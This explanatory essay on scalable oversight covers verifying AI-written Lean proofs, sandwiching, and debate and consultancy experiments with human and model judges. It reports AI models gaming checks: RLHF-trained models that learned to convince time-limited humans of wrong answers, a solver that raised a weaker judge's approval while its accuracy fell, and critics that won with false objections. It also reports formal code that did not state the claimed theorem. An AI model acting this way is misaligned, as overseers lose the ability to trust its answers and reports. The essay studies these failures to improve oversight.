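Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the manuscript's corollaries. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Xena's author reported that people had still not checked this systematically, but had no reason to expect failures.

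### Who reads the definitions?

Even finding out what a formal theorem says can take a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that wrote a formal proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for this step and used a different argument.

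The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating it in Lean requires an exact definition of everything on that list. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The author considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

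If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it, so the proof is good evidence against that mistake. It does not protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Somebody has to read the definitions to rule this out, but there is only about one line of definitions for every 7,700 lines of proof. The reader has to know what group theorists mean by each term, which is much easier than proving the theorem.

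Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic then gave the author access to. An overseer who trusts Anthropic less might prefer to rent a machine from someone else. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Still, relying on the machine and Lean requires much less trust than relying on a model's word, and other people can examine both.

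### Code, predictions and experiments

Someone who cannot write software can similarly check a program by seeing whether it passes a set of tests, provided that the tests cover what they want the program to do. Tests can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models argue about the answers to a standard set of programming tasks, and the arguments exposed cases where the tests did not match the instructions.

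An officer can also use this kind of check on claims about the physical world, by testing predictions. Suppose a model attributes a detector's noise to a nearby pump. It could predict that the noise at one particular frequency will halve when the pump is turned off and return when it is turned back on. Few other explanations would lead to that prediction, so success would be strong evidence even for an officer who doesn't know how a pump could disturb a mirror. The officer should write the prediction down before the test, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits a result afterwards. They also have to trust the instrument and make sure nobody turned off anything else at the same time.

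A well-run experiment can still test the wrong thing. Barish's 40-metre prototype had no power recycling, so even a sound measurement on it left open whether the full-size detector would be quiet enough. Collins could see this gap without being able to build either machine. A similar gap can exist between a formal statement and the theorem it is supposed to express.

Many claims have no proof, test run or affordable experiment to settle them. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to judge these claims by getting more information from the models.

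### Testing the overseer

To test a method of oversight, researchers need to know the right answers without telling the overseer. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in 2021, which became known as "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to answer questions they could not reliably answer alone. The experts don't help them, but score the answers at the end. The method has worked if the non-experts with the model come close to the experts' standard.

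In an early experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, non-experts who simply chatted with an unreliable model answered questions better than either they or the model did alone. They must have rejected some of the model's mistakes. This is encouraging, but the questions came from exams and reading tests with known answers.

Sandwiching depends on experts who can mark the answers correctly. In fields where specialists often disagree, as GDPval's graders did, the marks are only a rough guide. And when a model can do what no specialist has done, as with the 3SUM algorithm, no one may be able to score its answers. Researchers then have to assume that a method that worked on questions experts could mark will also work on harder ones.

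### A debate about a tunnel

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Suppose the funding officer wants to know whether a shallow tunnel would remove most of the gravity-gradient noise from a planned detector, the point on which Collins was out of date. In the format that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used, a debate might go like this:

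1. The officer reads both answers, says which seems right, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Say the officer chooses "yes", with a confidence of 60.
2. The organisers assign "yes" to one copy of a model and "no" to another. Neither copy knows which answer the officer chose.
3. Both write up to 100 words at the same time, so neither can react to the other. The first argues that wind changes the density of the air above the mirrors, that a shallow tunnel avoids this, and that a review from 2000 blames the weather. The second argues that ripples in the ground matter more, and cites a review from 2011.
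4. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, again at the same time. The second points out that its opponent's source is eleven years older, and that physicists have since found the effect of the air to be small. The first has to find a newer source, dispute the finding or change the subject.
5. After one more exchange, the officer reads the whole debate, chooses again and gives a new confidence.

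The officer can look up the newer review and check the second debater's claim about it without calculating anything. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. If it is, an honest debater can show the judge where a false argument fails, and that part may be simple enough to check even when the whole argument is not.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. They usually assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than guessing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

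### Missing text or missing expertise

The best-known early success came from Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. Their judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read, while the debaters could read and quote the stories. Human judges got 88% right with debate, against 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges got 76%, against 48%.

These judges lacked information. Anyone who could read the story could have answered the questions, so the debaters mainly had to supply the right quotations. When judges could read the text themselves, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak models to judge debates on mathematics, programming and logic, among other subjects. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

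An overseer often lacks expertise too. The funding officer could download every paper on gravity gradients and still not know which ones physicists rely on, or whether an equation applied to the planned detector. A good result with a hidden story is therefore weak evidence of how the officer would do.

More recent experiments do not hide a text from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged debates about COVID-19 claims and were right 70.1% of the time. Models told to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. People judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy.

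Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50%. The models in the table judged without instructions about what to believe.

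| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved significantly after reading a debate, but they started below 50% and did not end far above it. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the final figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Debate clearly moved people toward the right answer, but it is less clear that it made them more accurate than chance. Several judges' combined votes, weighted by their confidence, were more accurate, at 65.3%. Among all the judges who had read these debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident.

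Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved, while Gemma, a small open model, became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined, but not quite by a statistically significant amount. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

Even here, much of what the judges lacked was information. One debate depended on whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Someone who has never heard of Concorde is missing a fact they could understand without years of training. But the judges could not look it up, so they had to decide which debater to believe.

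### What makes a critique useful

The experiments of Elasky and colleagues come closer to testing a shortage of expertise, because their judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, which the researchers could mark by computer. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike in Carro and colleagues' debates, no model was told which answer to defend.

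Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models that the researchers tried. In those three, it improved judges' scores by 7 to 16 points, with equal weight given to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from recognising wrong answers. Judges tended to accept an answer when they heard only from the model that proposed it, whereas a critic could give them a specific reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program failed.

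In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers. These judges also tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of them when there was a critic. It was treating the critic's opinion as testimony, so in Hardwig's terms it had begun to defer to a critic that was no better at the task than it was.

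A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further argument hardly changed the verdicts. So an overseer might do well to ask one independent model to find the most serious flaw in an answer, then spend the remaining time checking that flaw. They would first need to know that the critic finds mistakes better than they do, and that they can check what it finds. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and all the judges were models. Earlier research found that written critiques also help people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics sometimes invent problems.

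The funding officer will often be unable to check a critic's objection. The officer can run a program that a critic says fails when the input is 7, 7 and 4, but may not know what to look for if the critic says that a noise calculation leaves out the coupling between two mirrors. Breaking that objection into smaller claims would help if one of them were simple enough to check, but there is no guarantee that any will be.

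### Training that rewards persuasion

Training on overseers' judgements may teach a model to be convincing instead of right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with people who had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training on human approval, the models convinced people more often but were not right more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

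Nobody had told the models to deceive, but an overseer judging one after such training would see fewer obvious errors and might conclude it had become more accurate.

The same thing happens with a model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its answers. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. As training continued, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell.

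They then added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solver's answer was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained it on the correct answers. Its accuracy also did not fall later in training, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers who can't measure accuracy would not know when to stop.

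The critic could mislead the judge too. In early attempts with no word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, accuracy rose but critics learned to win with false objections. A critic therefore helps against persuasive wrong answers only if the developers also prevent it from winning by persuasion alone.

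Debaters could also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters' arguments included a feature meant to trigger a bias, such as being longer than necessary. Judges who mentioned a bias in their explanations sided with the debater using such a feature about as often as judges who did not (8 of 13 cases, compared with 104 of 162). Judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the others. Eight cases is a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that looking for contradictions may protect a judge better than knowing that the other side might be manipulative.

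### An immersed outsider as judge

Collins might have judged a physics debate better than most funding officers could. He asked Barish about power recycling, and a judge needs to ask that sort of question if neither debater has raised the point. Project managers and specialist journalists may have similar abilities in their own fields.

Such a person could also check whether a formal statement, a set of tests or a prototype represents what people in the field care about. That requires a good grasp of the field's language but not the ability to produce the proof or build the machine. They would be less useful where a debate depends on a long calculation, which the overseer would need software or a specialist to check.

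An immersed outsider may have less at stake than a specialist. A gravitational-wave physicist who judges a rival detector could gain or lose funding, whereas Collins had no detector to promote. But he learned what was credible from the physicists, so he would tend to share their mistakes, and his agreement with them would be weaker evidence that they were right.

Debate may be particularly helpful to a judge whose expertise has faded. A debater could have corrected Collins's outdated belief about tunnels in a few sentences by showing him the 2011 review. He mainly lacked information, and debate has helped most when judges lack information. A debater would find it harder to restore his sense of which newcomers deserved to be taken seriously.

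The informed social scientists' marks in the second physics test give some reason to expect that partial immersion helps, but marking short answers is easier than judging a debate between two models competing to win. None of these debate experiments compared immersed outsiders with laypeople and specialists. Researchers could give all three groups the same debates and papers. If the outsiders judged almost as well as the specialists, that would be strong evidence that they had the expertise the task required. If laypeople did just as well, the papers and the debate would have been enough without immersion.

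### When no debater can quote the deciding point

Debaters can use only what they can put into words. Suppose that in the early 1970s a laboratory had asked two models why its TEA laser did not work. One might have blamed the gas mixture and the other the power supply, and each could have quoted papers. The judge would have chosen the better argument, but the laser would still have failed because of a long lead that neither model had mentioned. Carro and colleagues' judges had to choose one of two statements. That suits an experiment where one statement is always true, but judges in a laboratory also need to be able to answer that neither side has shown the cause.

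The debate might still have been useful if it had produced something to try. A debater could have suggested comparing photographs of the failed laser and a working one, or copying the working arrangement one part at a time. Either could have shown that the lead mattered, even if nobody knew it beforehand. This works for relational tacit knowledge, but another round of debate will not help if the deciding point is how tissue looks or feels to a surgeon and nobody can describe it.

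Domain-specific discrimination causes a different problem. Suppose two models had debated Weber's 1996 paper for a member of Congress. The model defending the paper could have quoted it at length. Its opponent could have cited physicists' refutations of Weber's earlier claims, but not of this one, because physicists had not thought a refutation worth writing. A careful layperson might reasonably have sided with the defender because the paper was published and had no direct reply.

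An immersed outsider would have known why there was no reply, but the outsider's own knowledge, rather than anything in the debate, would have settled the matter. The member of Congress could not have checked that knowledge by reading the transcript, and so would have had to defer to the outsider after asking about their track record and whether they had anything to gain.
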